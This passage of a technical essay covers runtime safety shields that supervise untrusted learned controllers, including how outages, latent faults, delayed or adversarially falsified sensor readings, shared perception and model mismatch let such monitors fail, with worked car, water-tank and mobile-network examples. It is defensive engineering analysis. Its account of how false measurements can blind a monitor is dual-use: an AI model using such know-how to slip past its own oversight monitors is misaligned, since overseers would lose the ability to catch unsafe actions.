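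A single perturbation can change both *m* and *x*. For example, a dip in the power supply might disturb the motors and crash the monitor at the same time. Brat and Pai recommend that whatever causes the untrusted controller to fail should not also disable the monitor or the backup.

The composite kernel *V* is the largest set of pairs that passes this test:

A pair (*x*, *m*) is in *V* if *x* is in the safe set and some response available in condition *m* keeps the pair in *V*, whatever the perturbations do to *x* and *m*.

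A shield is viable when the current pair is in *V*. The plant then stays in the safe set through every allowed pattern of outages. An outage is any interval in which the shield doesn't perform its function.

This definition depends heavily on which outages are "allowed". If the shield may stay down forever, the untrusted controller runs the plant alone, and only plants that need no shield pass the test. The designer has to state a limit, such as "no outage lasts longer than half a second", and *m* may need a timer or a counter to track it. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) uses such a timer. It models intermittent losses of sensing, communication or actuation as unstable modes, and a small automaton limits how much of the time those modes may be active.

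Pairing a mode with a continuous state is standard in the theory of hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. *Synthesizing Switching Controllers for Hybrid Systems by Continuous Invariant Generation* (2013) assigns each mode its own safe region and looks for an invariant set of these pairs. The controller in that work chooses when to switch, but most switches in the composite model are outside the shield's control.

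A shield can enforce its property whenever it is working and still have an empty composite kernel. With its shield running at every step, the water tank was safe forever from six states. But its composite kernel is empty if the shield can miss single steps, though never two in a row, and the untrusted controller sets the valve in those steps.

The tank starts at level 2 with the valve open. If the shield commands "open" and nothing flows out, the tank rises to level 3. If the shield then misses a step, the controller can command "open" again, and if nothing flows out again, the tank reaches level 4 with the valve open, which is a lost state. If the shield instead commands "close" at the start, a unit may flow out in each of the next two steps. If the shield misses the second step and the controller commands "close", the tank can end up at level 1 with the valve closed, which is also a lost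 state.

From each of the other five states, one badly timed missed step can also lose the tank. A larger tank would only postpone the loss, because while nothing flows out, every missed step can add a unit and the shield cannot remove any.

### How much room an outage costs

We can use the car example to calculate how much stopping distance an outage adds. The car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall, the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Without outages, the car needs 40 metres to stop.

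Suppose the shield fails for half a second, nobody notices, and the untrusted controller accelerates throughout. The car covers 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 metres per second, then needs another 46.2 metres to stop. It must therefore be at least 56.6 metres from the wall when the outage begins to stop in time. A shield that checks only twice a second needs the same distance, because in both cases the controller can accelerate for half a second without being checked.

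The car's margin is the distance left over after a full stop. Full braking leaves the margin unchanged, but at an acceleration of 3 it shrinks at 1.6 times the car's speed. An outage at that acceleration therefore reduces the margin by 1.6 times the distance the car covers while the shield is down.

A second outage straight after the first uses up more margin because the car is already going faster. The car travels 11.1 metres during the second outage and uses up 17.8 metres of margin, which raises the total to 74.4 metres. If the shield comes back for one second between the outages and brakes, the second outage uses up 13.8 metres.

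| Outages allowed | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| One of 0.5 s | 56.6 m |
| Two of 0.5 s, one second of braking between | 70.4 m |
| Two of 0.5 s, back to back | 74.4 m |
| Half-second outages that recur for ever | No distance is enough |

The last row holds even if outages are rare. Suppose the car has stopped 100 metres from the wall. In each outage, the untrusted controller drives it forward for half a second before the shield returns and brakes, which leaves the car 0.6 metres closer to the wall. The car hits the wall on the 167th outage. At one outage a day that takes more than five months, but the composite kernel is still empty.

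*Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* is more hopeful about its algorithms, which can tolerate recurring failures if the system returns to normal "sufficiently" often. In normal operation, those algorithms undo the damage by pulling the system back towards a target, whereas the car's brakes can stop it but can't regain the lost 0.6 metres. A backup that could also reverse could regain that distance between outages, given enough time and a clear road behind.

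Engineers have built versions of this reasoning into controllers. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), the system executes the complex controller's command only if the plant would stay safe and recoverable whether or not the computer restarts. *Mode-Prefix-Based Control of Switched Linear Systems with Applications to Fault Tolerance* (2025) considers the case where some sensors fail at the worst possible moment and then report only noise. In one example, a controller that used past measurements kept every plotted trajectory within a precomputed bound, while a controller without memory exceeded it at least once.

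A margin can also allow planned outages. In *Stability and Safety through Event-Triggered Intermittent Control* (2022), a spacecraft's controller switches off when the state is well inside the safe set, because the state needs some time to reach the boundary. *Intermittent Safety Filters for Event-Triggered Safety Maneuvers* (2023) applies the idea to a safety filter for satellites and proves that the state stays in the safe set while the filter switches on and off. The proof relies on a trigger that monitors the margin and switches the filter back on in time, so the result doesn't cover a crash that also disables the trigger.

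### A brake that latches

In all these outages the car was fail-open, meaning the untrusted controller's commands kept reaching the plant after the shield was lost. In the opposite arrangement, called fail-closed, the brakes could stay off only while they receive a steady signal from the shield, and engage at full strength when the signal stops.

If the brakes respond instantly, the car needs 40 metres however often the shield fails. If they take a tenth of a second to respond, it needs 43.2 metres to allow for one outage.

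That small delay still matters if the brakes release as soon as the signal returns. In each outage, the untrusted controller accelerates the car from a standstill for a tenth of a second, and the car ends up 2.4 centimetres closer to the wall. If outages recur, the kernel is still empty, though the collision happens much later.

A latching brake solves this by staying on until somebody resets it, so a second outage can't move the car. The composite kernel is no longer empty. At 20 metres per second, it contains every state at least 43.2 metres from the wall. The guarantee now depends on somebody checking, before each reset, that the car still has room for another outage. Releasing the brake after every outage without this check would bring the creep back.

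The tradeoff is that the car cannot continue its journey, at least until the reset. This is acceptable because a stationary car is safe, but a drone that stopped its motors when it lost a signal would fall.

*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes two ways to deal with a state outside the viability kernel: study the system's resilience or redefine the problem. The latch redefines the problem. The shield fails as often as before, but the untrusted controller no longer gets control of the car during an outage.

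### Faults that show and faults that don't

The latching brake can react to a crash because a crash interrupts the signal. Here, a perturbation is "surfaced" if it affects something that the shield, or whatever monitors it, can observe. A latent fault has no observed effect until someone needs the failed function.

Suppose a memory error changes the shield's braking figure from 5 to 10. The shield keeps running and sending its signal, but it now calculates that a car at 20 metres per second can stop in 20 metres. It therefore doesn't brake until the car is 20 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

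In the composite model, *m* has moved from "working" to "failed unnoticed", but every observation is the same. A response can depend only on observations, so it must be the same in both conditions.

A designer can try to make the fault visible. Brat and Pai distinguish a genuine violation, which should trigger the backup, from an abnormal deviation such as a false alarm or a missed one, which should trigger a self-test. A self-test that catches the altered braking figure turns a latent fault into a surfaced one, and the latch can then do its work. (How likely a latent fault is to be present when the shield is needed depends largely on how often somebody tests for it.)

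The alternative is to act on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. If the shield reloads its software every ten seconds, no corruption of that software lasts more than ten seconds. That is far too slow for the car, because in that time the untrusted controller could take it from 20 to 50 metres per second, and it would need 600 metres to stop.

*Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control* (Romagnoli, Krogh and colleagues, 2018) works out such a schedule for a quadrotor drone. Because an attacker may have altered the drone's flight software undetected, a small trusted program, the hypervisor, cuts off communication at intervals and reloads a clean copy. A safety controller then steers the drone back towards its current reference point before normal flight resumes.

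Normal flight and the reload together form a period of "uncertain control", and the question is how long it may last. Romagnoli and colleagues answer it with two nested sets around the reference point. The larger set respects all the operating limits, and the safety controller works everywhere in it. The smaller set is where normal flight may begin. They require three things:

1. From any state in the larger set, the safety controller keeps the drone in that set.
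2. Within a finite time, it brings the drone into the smaller set and holds it there.
3. From any state in the smaller set, no command available to an attacker can drive the drone out of the larger set before the uncertain period ends.

Together these conditions let the cycle repeat indefinitely. Each period of uncertain control starts in the smaller set and ends in the larger one. The safety controller then restores the margin, which the car's brakes could not do. This is very nearly a composite kernel, with the uncertain period as the allowed outage.

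For the simulated quadrotor, the period was 0.18 seconds. A reload took 0.03 seconds, which left at most 0.15 seconds of normal flight at a time. Even this required the hypervisor to limit torques during normal flight to half a percent of what the motors could produce, so that an attacker couldn't tip the drone over quickly. The safety controller could use full torque.

The guarantee also depends on a hypervisor that never fails. Romagnoli and colleagues keep it small enough to verify completely, and they place the operating system and both controllers outside the trusted part. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) applies the same requirement to software that gathers evidence of its own safety while it runs. The tools that produce this evidence must also be shown to be reliable, so a model checker used at runtime must itself be certified for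 that use. Each added layer of protection needs the same justification, until one is simple enough to trust on other grounds.

### Viability in adaptive software and in agents that need repair

Researchers on self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as conditions change, have borrowed the term "viability". Villegas, Müller and Tamura (2013), in *Managing Viability Zone Dynamics for the Assurance of Self-Adaptive Systems*, define a system's "viability zone" as the states in which its requirements hold. The variables that describe the zone may include measurements of both the adaptation mechanism and the system it adapts, much as *m* appears alongside *x*. They also observe that the zone shifts whenever the software changes its own structure. Their paper is a seminar abstract that cites Aubin and colleagues and argues for a research direction without experiments.

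A viability zone is closer to the safe set than to the viability kernel, despite its name. The car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour still meets its requirement not to hit anything, so it would be in the zone.

*Enforcing Resilience in Cyber-physical Systems via Equilibrium Verification at Runtime* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2023) turned the idea into a working method. One of its examples is a search-and-rescue robot that must avoid coming too close to a person in more than 95% of runs. Before deployment, a model checker derives the conditions under which a probabilistic model of the robot meets that requirement. While the robot runs, the method updates the model's uncertain values from observations and checks the conditions again. It then picks the actions most likely to keep the robot in its zone.

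The evaluation covered two case studies and 24 artificially generated systems. It provides evidence about protecting a robot from changes such as smoke or low bandwidth, but none of the nine variables listed for the robot describes whether the verifier itself is working.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a single-author preprint about what makes something an agent, does include the protected thing's condition in the state. Its agent is on a small simulated ring, and its state includes a bit that records damage and a budget that repairs draw on. Tsiokos computed the viability kernel exactly, as with the water tank, by removing indefensible states until only defensible ones remained. When he removed the repair action but kept the other drains on the budget, the kernel was empty. In another experiment, he varied the chance of damage and the amount of budget a repair used, and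 the kernel ranged from 0 to 56 states.

As with the car, something that suffers damage and can't undo it has no guarantee of lasting. But the result shows little about how much damage is tolerable, because Tsiokos counts a move as safe only if every outcome with a probability above zero is safe. By that definition, a 10% chance of damage and a 70% chance produce the same kernel, so only a change in how much repair consumes can change the kernel gradually.

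## What happens when the shield receives wrong or late information?

A correct shield can permit an unsafe command if it receives a wrong reading. Suppose the water tank is at level 3 with the valve open. The shield should forbid another "open", but the sensor reports level 2. Either command is safe at level 2 with the valve open, so the shield lets the controller choose "open". If it does, and nothing flows out during that step, the tank reaches level 4 with the valve still open, and from there no command can rule out an overflow.

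How well a designer can guard against wrong or late readings depends on what she can assume about them. She may be able to assume a limit on the size of the error or the age of a reading. An adversary who chooses the false readings is the hardest case, because the only limit may then be the number of sensors the adversary controls.

### Noise within known limits

If a reading can be wrong only by a known amount, the shield can treat every state within that amount as possible and permit a command only if it is safe in all of them. This prevents missed interventions but can cause needless ones. The car, for example, needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If its distance reading may be off by 1 metre and its speed reading by half a metre per second, the backup has to take over when the distance reading is still 43 metres. If both errors are in the safe direction, the car is really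 44 metres from the wall and needs only 38 to stop, so the backup takes over six metres early.

Sometimes no margin is large enough. Suppose the tank's sensor can be off by one level in either direction, and it reads 2 with the valve open. The true level could be 1, 2 or 3. Closing the valve is unsafe if the level is 1, and leaving it open is unsafe if the level is 3, so no command is safe for every possible level. Even if the shield starts with the exact level and uses its earlier readings, noise can leave it without a safe command within a few steps from any of the six recoverable states.

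Adding one more safe level to the tank would let a shield that relies on the latest reading keep it safe. But the shield would permit exactly one command for each reading and valve position, leaving the untrusted controller no choice. With perfect readings, the controller could choose freely in four of the taller tank's eight recoverable states.

Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues, in *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, define how much a monitor's output may change when its input changes a little. A monitor is ε-δ robust if, for any two sequences of readings,

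distance between the inputs ≤ ε implies distance between the outputs ≤ δ.

Finkbeiner and colleagues use the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The monitor treats any reading of 300 or more as a sensor error and repeats the last acceptable value. The monitor raises an alarm if the filtered value is above 120 or below 60. They argue that the filter either passes a change on unaltered or ignores it, so the output never changes by more than the input did.

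That is true for most readings but not near the cutoff. If the last acceptable value was 110, a reading of 299 produces an output of 299, while a reading of 301 produces 110. Changing the input by 2 therefore changes the output by 189. The paper, which reports work in progress, acknowledges that this cutoff matters for robustness and leaves the issue to later work.

The alarm has a similar problem. It stays silent at 60 and goes off at any value below 60, however close. Finkbeiner and colleagues call such checks "fragile by nature", and every monitor that gives a yes-or-no answer has a boundary like this. A margin can move the boundary to where a wrong answer causes only a needless intervention, but it can't remove the boundary.

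Their tool checks robustness by searching for two input sequences that differ by at most ε but produce outputs as far apart as possible. The search took at most 100 seconds for a robust pancreas monitor at the sequence lengths they tried, and much longer for a monitor that was not robust. They consider the analysis practical because a monitor is far simpler than the controller it watches.

A limit on the total error does not cover a sensor that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong. For such sensors, Finkbeiner and colleagues propose limiting the number of outliers, whatever their size.

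### Late readings

A late reading can accurately describe a state the plant has already left. Suppose the car's distance and speed readings are half a second old and the speed was 20 metres per second. If the shield has stored the commands it passed in that half second, and they were to hold speed, it can calculate that the car has moved 10 metres, so the old distance reading must be at least 50 metres. Without that record, the shield must allow for full acceleration, and the minimum rises to 56.6 metres, the same as for a half-second outage.

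*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* builds the delay into the safety game. Playing with a delay of δ steps amounts to choosing each command δ steps in advance. An ordinary shield needs only the current state, but a shield with delayed readings also needs memory.

In the tank example, the right command depends on the shield's last command as well as the latest reading. Suppose each reading arrives one step late, and the latest shows level 2 with the valve open. Since then one unit has flowed in and perhaps one has flowed out, so the level is now 2 or 3. If the last command was "open", the valve is still open, and the shield has to close it in case the level is 3. If the last command was "close", the valve is now closed, and the shield has to open it in case the level is 2.

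With this one-step delay, the tank can still have a shield, but the shield always permits exactly one command. With a two-step delay, the tank could be at any of three levels at any time, and no command is safe for all three.

If the shield cannot win from a state under a short delay, it cannot win from that state under a longer one. To save work, the algorithm therefore solves the game for a short delay, removes the losing states, and then moves on to the next longer delay.

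When the shield replaces a command, it can use two scores to choose among the safe replacements. *Towards Responsible AI* defines a state's "controllability" as the longest delay under which the state is still safe, and its "robustness" by how far it is from an unsafe state in the game. Choosing replacements that lead to robust states should reduce later interventions. The researchers tested their shields in Carla, a driving simulator, where a car had to avoid pedestrians and other cars at intersections. The guarantee covers only delays up to the worst case that the designer wrote into the game.

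### Acting on every possible state

When information is noisy, late or missing because the sensors can't measure everything that matters, several states fit what the shield has received. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an autonomous aircraft on its final approach while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The aircraft's perception system reports the vehicle's position as right, middle or left, sometimes incorrectly. A monitor must decide from the sequence of reports whether to abort the landing.

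The simplest version of the monitor keeps a list of possible states. When a report arrives, it replaces each state with all the states that could follow it, then deletes those that could not have produced the report. After the reports "right", "middle" and "left", four states are still possible, because the vehicle could be in the middle or on the left and the aircraft could be in either of the two zones closest to the runway. The monitor takes the highest risk on the list as the current risk. In this example, the highest risk comes from the state with the vehicle in the middle and the aircraft in the closest zone, even though the last report was "left".

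The monitor can update the list of possible states quickly, but it treats a barely possible state the same as a likely one, so the aircraft might abort many landings that would have been safe. Probabilities can help, and if all the uncertainty is random, the monitor can store one for each state and update them as efficiently as the list.

Monitoring becomes difficult when some of the uncertainty is random and some is not. For example, the sensor's errors may have known probabilities, while there is too little data to assign probabilities to the vehicle's movements. The monitor then has to track a separate set of probabilities for each way the vehicle might behave, and Junges and colleagues show that the memory this takes can grow exponentially. Their alternative goes back over the whole sequence of reports and computes the worst-case risk directly, in polynomial time.

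### Readings that an adversary can falsify

Engineers can estimate the risk of a missed intervention when errors are random and occur at a known rate. An adversary's errors have no such rate, because the adversary can choose the timing and values that do the most harm. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) asks when a monitor can still do its job if an adversary has falsified some of its measurements.

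The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells, the areas that individual antennas serve. A monitor switches to a simple backup controller if the cells come too close to overload. Some of the monitor's measurements come from counters inside the base stations and others from customers' handsets, which anyone can own. Cryptography can prove which handset sent a report, but not that the report gives a fair picture of the network.

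The difficulty is easier to see with the car, which is travelling at 20 metres per second and has two distance sensors, one of which may be wrong. One reads 60 metres and the other 35. The car has 20 metres to spare if the first reading is correct, but should already have braked if the second is, and the readings alone don't show which to trust. A third sensor would identify the wrong reading, because the two correct ones would agree.

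Al-Eryani's condition generalises this. A plant is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. It is *k*-sparse observable if this remains true after any *k* measurement channels are removed. The car with three distance sensors is 2-sparse observable, since any one of them gives the distance.

The theorem concerns a monitor that may interrupt the untrusted controller only after the plant has left the "trigger set", the region where that controller should be free to run. It assumes noiseless measurements and an instantaneous switch to the backup. The monitor can then guarantee safety against an adversary who controls any *q* channels if and only if the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable.

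One direction of the proof uses an earlier result about estimating a state from corrupted sensors. If the plant is 2*q*-sparse observable, only one state is consistent with the measurements when at most *q* channels are false. The monitor can therefore work out the true state, and the usual safety proof applies.

The condition is also necessary. If it fails, a safe history of the plant and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements. Each history requires only *q* channels to be false, but they are different channels, which is why the condition involves 2*q*. As with a latent fault, the monitor has to respond to both histories in the same way, so it will either interrupt a safe plant or miss an unsafe one. More computing power, more training data or a perfect model of the plant would not help, because the measurements lack the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

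This half also needs the assumption that the untrusted controller can drive the plant into the hidden unsafe state. In the six-cell network that Al-Eryani simulated, the controller could not do this when it controlled only one or two actuators. Such a network might be safe even though it fails the condition.

### How many false channels are too many?

The reference network is a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, six from handsets and two from base-station counters. The monitor tolerates one false channel if the safety condition covers every cell, two if it covers only a single cell or two cells on opposite sides of the ring, and three if it covers only the total load.

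The number rises because the monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the plant is on. An error that moves apparent load from one cell to another can hide an overload in one of them, but it doesn't change the total. Narrowing the condition does not always raise the number, which fell back to one when the condition covered three of the six cells.

Trusted measurements made a larger difference. With a third base-station counter, the network tolerated two false channels, assuming any channel could be false. But the adversary in this model can't alter the counters, and all three together determine the state of the whole network. Taking this into account raised the number of false channels tolerated from two to six, which is all the handset channels. With only two counters, doing so didn't raise the number, because the benefit appears only when the trusted channels can determine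 the state by themselves.

These small numbers come from an idealised linear model, and Al-Eryani claims that the mechanisms hold, not that the exact integers do. Operators should be careful with the numbers because small errors in the model can inflate them. In one test, he estimated the network's model from simulated data with an error of about 0.14%. The exact calculation then gave a tolerance of three false channels, when the true number was one, because the errors made some hidden states look faintly visible. He therefore recommends that engineers count a state as visible only if its effect on the measurements exceeds a stated minimum.

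### Safety at the price of availability

The theorem does not rule out a monitor that can interrupt a plant still inside its trigger set. Like the monitor for the landing aircraft, Al-Eryani's "set-valued" monitor computes all the states that fit the measurements. It hands over to the backup if any of these states is outside the trigger set, so it can't miss a dangerous state as long as the true state is among those it computed.

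He compared five rules in a simulation of the same attack without noise. A load deviation of 1 counts as overload.

| Rule for the monitor | Peak deviation | Backup takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Use one state that fits, as chosen by the adversary | 52.9 | Never |
| Use the least-squares best fit | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Hand over when the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Use the worst state that fits | 0.580 | Step 13 |
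| Use the worst state that fits, without correcting for its age | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The set-valued monitor let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the most cautious rule did and still prevented overload. The least-squares monitor did about as well in this one test but has no comparable guarantee. The last row shows the combined effect of delay and falsification. The monitor needs a series of measurements to work out a state, and the result is the state at the start of that series. By the time the monitor acted on this old state, the network had been overloaded for two steps.

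With noise, the set of possible states grows, and so does the number of needless interventions. Suppose the learned controller should be free to run while the safety measure is at most τ₀, and the monitor intervenes when the worst possible value exceeds τ. If the noise is at most *v*, the controller gets the freedom it should have exactly when

γ ≥ 2*v* / (τ − τ₀).

Here γ measures how strongly a safety-relevant change shows in the channels that remain after the worst 2*q* are removed. In the reference network, γ was 0.913, τ₀ was 0.20 and τ was 0.30, so the formula allows noise up to about 0.046. Safety holds in every case, but if γ is zero, the set of possible states has no limit and the backup stays in control permanently.

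An adversary who can bring the network near the edge of the trigger set can still force the backup to take over whenever they choose. In a mobile network, this may only reduce efficiency, but a needless intervention can also do harm.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pitched it nose down. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling.

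*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to false data about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle is too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the computers push the nose down when they detect that it is too large. These protections did a shield's job, although they were part of the aircraft's ordinary flight control system, and they briefly overrode the pilots.

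One of the three units that supplied the aircraft's angle-of-attack data was faulty and sent brief, false spikes labelled as valid. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single false one can't shift far. They could not safely do this for the angle of attack because two of the sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

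The computers therefore averaged one sensor from each side and used all three for cross-checks. If either of those two sensors differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If a unit deviated for more than one second, the computers rejected it for the rest of the flight.

When the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers accepted the next pair of values without repeating the cross-check that had triggered it. A single short spike did no harm because it was over by then. On this flight, one spike started the hold and another was present when it ended. The false value was 50.6 degrees and the true one about 2.3, so the average jumped to about 26 degrees.

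Two protections responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. When the spike ended, the false value faded slowly because a limit meant to smooth out errors restricted how fast the average could change. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A milder pitch-down followed within three minutes.

A larger false angle, above 30 degrees, would have done less harm because the computers would have switched to a mode without one of the two protections. The designers had also limited the protections near the ground. Below 500 feet, the main one acted only if the high angle lasted two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected the faulty unit.

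The other two units worked normally throughout, so the computers had enough information to reject the second spike, but their algorithm did not use that information at that point. Three sensors can expose one false reading only if the software compares them each time.

Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the algorithm after a problem in flight tests. Its safety assessment considered a pitch-down caused by false angle-of-attack data, but not this sequence of events, because the analysis of the sensor unit had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. The ATSB concluded that engineers would probably have found the flaw if they had systematically tried every type of input in each of the algorithm's modes, and especially in the transitions between modes.

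This was the only known pitch-down of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, which is within the rate that certification guidance allowed for an effect of that severity. According to the ATSB, Airbus still redesigned the algorithm, and the maker of the sensor unit agreed to modify its self-tests so that they would be more likely to detect the fault.

### When the shield and the controller share their perception

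A monitor can have many inputs, none of them independent. Al-Eryani simulated a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed with one another. It caught an agent that was wrong, whose score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when false measurements misled the agents consistently, each agent drew the correct conclusion from the data it received, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network went far into overload.

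*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar weakness in the shields, or "guards", of self-driving cars. Engineers can often verify a conventional program that checks a planned manoeuvre against the positions of other road users. But those positions usually come from learned perception, which nobody can verify to the same standard, especially for scenes unlike its training data. If the controller and the guard share a perception system and it misses a pedestrian, the controller may plan a manoeuvre that would hit her, and the guard will approve it.

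Perception can also fail after detecting something. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing her classification among vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown, so it never predicted a path for her. A guard that relied on those predicted paths would have had nothing to check the car's plan against.

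One response is to give the guard its own sensors and conventional software, as in a simple emergency braking system. Its crude view of the road is easier to verify, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. Sudden braking can also be dangerous or unpleasant, and the main controller has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard. However, they note that although accidents have many causes, the possible responses in the last second are essentially braking or swerving. A simple guard might therefore be enough if engineers could show that it always picks the right one.

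Another reply is to choose a property that needs less perception. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can use a guard that relies on ordinary navigation equipment and doesn't have to recognise anything. A shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need to identify pedestrians and cyclists. Even on a public road, the guard could detect objects without classifying them and keep the car outside a large box around each one. This approach is less secure, because detecting an unclassified object may still require learned perception, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it hard to prove that the simpler task is more reliable.

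The guard could also have a second learned perception system, with different sensors or training data, but the two systems' errors are likely to coincide because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. If the errors were independent, two systems that each missed one object in 10,000 would both miss the same object only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby reject this calculation as simplistic, since testing can't establish independence at such low rates. The problem is worse when systems share more than their inputs. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of common failures when a single learned model both predicts the future and proposes or scores the actions, because errors in its internal representation affect both tasks.

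Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for a second learned system, as a layer between the controller and a conventional emergency guard. In their example, the main controller classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard, which can't tell a box from a rock, would brake hard at the last moment. A learned safety layer that also treats the object as an unknown obstacle could change lanes earlier, so that the guard never has to act. Nuclear power stations similarly use a limitation system to keep the plant within bounds, which means the separate shutdown system has to stop the reactor less often. The safety case depends on the conventional guard, and errors in the learned layer mainly affect how often that guard has to intervene.

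## What happens when the world departs from the shield's model?

A shield with perfect readings that runs at every step can still let the plant leave the safe set, because the model it uses to predict the plant may be wrong. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 5 metres per second squared to 4 but the shield's model still uses 5, the shield starts braking from 20 metres per second only when the wall is 40 metres away. The car then hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

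### Designing for a larger disturbance

A robust shield permits a command only if the plant would stay safe under every disturbance in a stated set. For the car, the designer can treat a wet road, a downhill slope or a tailwind as an unknown push towards the wall of up to *W* metres per second squared. The backup can then count on braking of only *b* − *W*, and the car needs a distance of

*v*² / (2(*b* − *W*)).

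| Largest push allowed for, *W* | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m |
| 1 | 50 m |
| 2 | 67 m |
| 3 | 100 m |
| 4 | 200 m |
| 5 | No distance is enough |

Raising *W* from 0 to 1 makes the shield intervene 10 metres earlier, while raising it from 3 to 4 makes it intervene 100 metres earlier. On a dry, level road, a shield built for *W* = 3 intervenes 60 metres earlier than it has to.

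A barrier filter becomes more restrictive in a similar way. Its condition on the command must still hold after the designer subtracts the fastest rate at which the disturbance could shrink the margin *h*. With *W* = 1 and α = 1, the filter forbids acceleration at 20 metres per second from 75 metres away instead of 60. The 75-metre figure assumes that the designer has also recalculated *h* for the weaker braking. Without that change, the filter will require braking of 6 metres per second squared at 40 metres, but the brakes can deliver only 5.

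A filter that plans ahead has to replace its single predicted path with a tube that contains every path the disturbance could produce, and the whole tube must stay inside the safe set. Suppose wind can push a drone 5 centimetres sideways in each step. After ten steps without correction, the drone could be half a metre off on either side, so in a corridor two metres wide only the middle metre is available for planning. If the drone's controller removes half of the error at each step, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres, and 1.8 metres of the corridor are available.

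A designer adds disturbance to a discrete shield by giving the environment extra moves in the game. The water tank's shield assumed that at most one unit flows out per step. Suppose the designer also allows for a single surge of two units at an unpredictable time. Until the surge happens, only four of the six recoverable states remain recoverable, and each permits exactly one command, so the untrusted controller has no choice. If the designer allows for two surges, no state is recoverable, however far apart the surges are, because ordinary demand can keep the tank from refilling between them. If a surge could happen at every step, even a larger tank wouldn't help, because the valve lets in only one unit per step.

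These worst-case designs give a once-in-a-decade gust the same weight as a daily one. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, use probabilities instead. They assume a known distribution over the ways the plant might behave, and their filter scores a command by

−(1/β) log E[exp(−β*h*)],

where *h* is the margin at the next step, E is the average over the possible outcomes and β sets how heavily bad outcomes count. Suppose a command leads to a margin of 1 with 90% probability and −1 otherwise. The plain average is 0.8. With β = 1 the score is 0.51, and with β = 5 it is −0.54, so a cautious filter would reject a command that looks good on average.

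The resulting guarantee weakens over time because every step carries some risk. If the risk is at most one in 1,000 per step and the filter runs ten times a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 55% after a minute and practically zero after an hour. These figures are lower bounds, so the plant may be far safer in practice.

### A disturbance beyond the bound

Whatever bound the designer chooses, the world can exceed it. With a barrier filter, a small excess may do only a little harm. Suppose an unmodelled disturbance makes the margin shrink faster than the filter predicts, by at most δ. The filter still enforces its condition on the predicted rate, so the true rate satisfies

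rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h* − δ.

When *h* has fallen to −δ/α, the right-hand side is zero and the margin can't shrink further. So if the plant starts in the safe set, *h* never drops below −δ/α. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. The plant may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance and goes to zero as the disturbance does.

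Suppose a warehouse cart must stop at a painted line in front of a shelf. The filter sets the cart's speed directly, and *h* is the distance to the line. A slight slope, missing from the filter's model, carries the cart towards the shelf at an extra 0.1 metres per second. With α = 1, the cart comes to rest up to 10 centimetres past the line, and with α = 5, up to 2 centimetres. To compensate, the designer can paint the line that much further from the shelf.

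This works because the cart can hold its position on the slope by driving backwards at 0.1 metres per second. A cart with no reverse gear would keep rolling. The braking car has the same problem. If its margin at 20 metres per second falls to minus 2 metres, the filter requires braking of 5.5, which is more than the brakes can deliver. Input-to-state safety needs spare actuator power outside the safe set, and it does not predict how large the next disturbance will be.

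### When no command is acceptable

If a filter requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, its optimization is infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies all its constraints. Constraints can also conflict with one another. Suppose a lorry is following the car closely, and a second rule limits braking to 3 so that the lorry doesn't hit the car. At 20 metres per second and 48 metres from the wall, the original filter (with α = 1) requires braking of at least 3, so only braking of exactly 3 satisfies both rules. At 46 metres it requires at least 3.5, and no command satisfies both. The solver then reports failure, but the car must still send the brakes a command.

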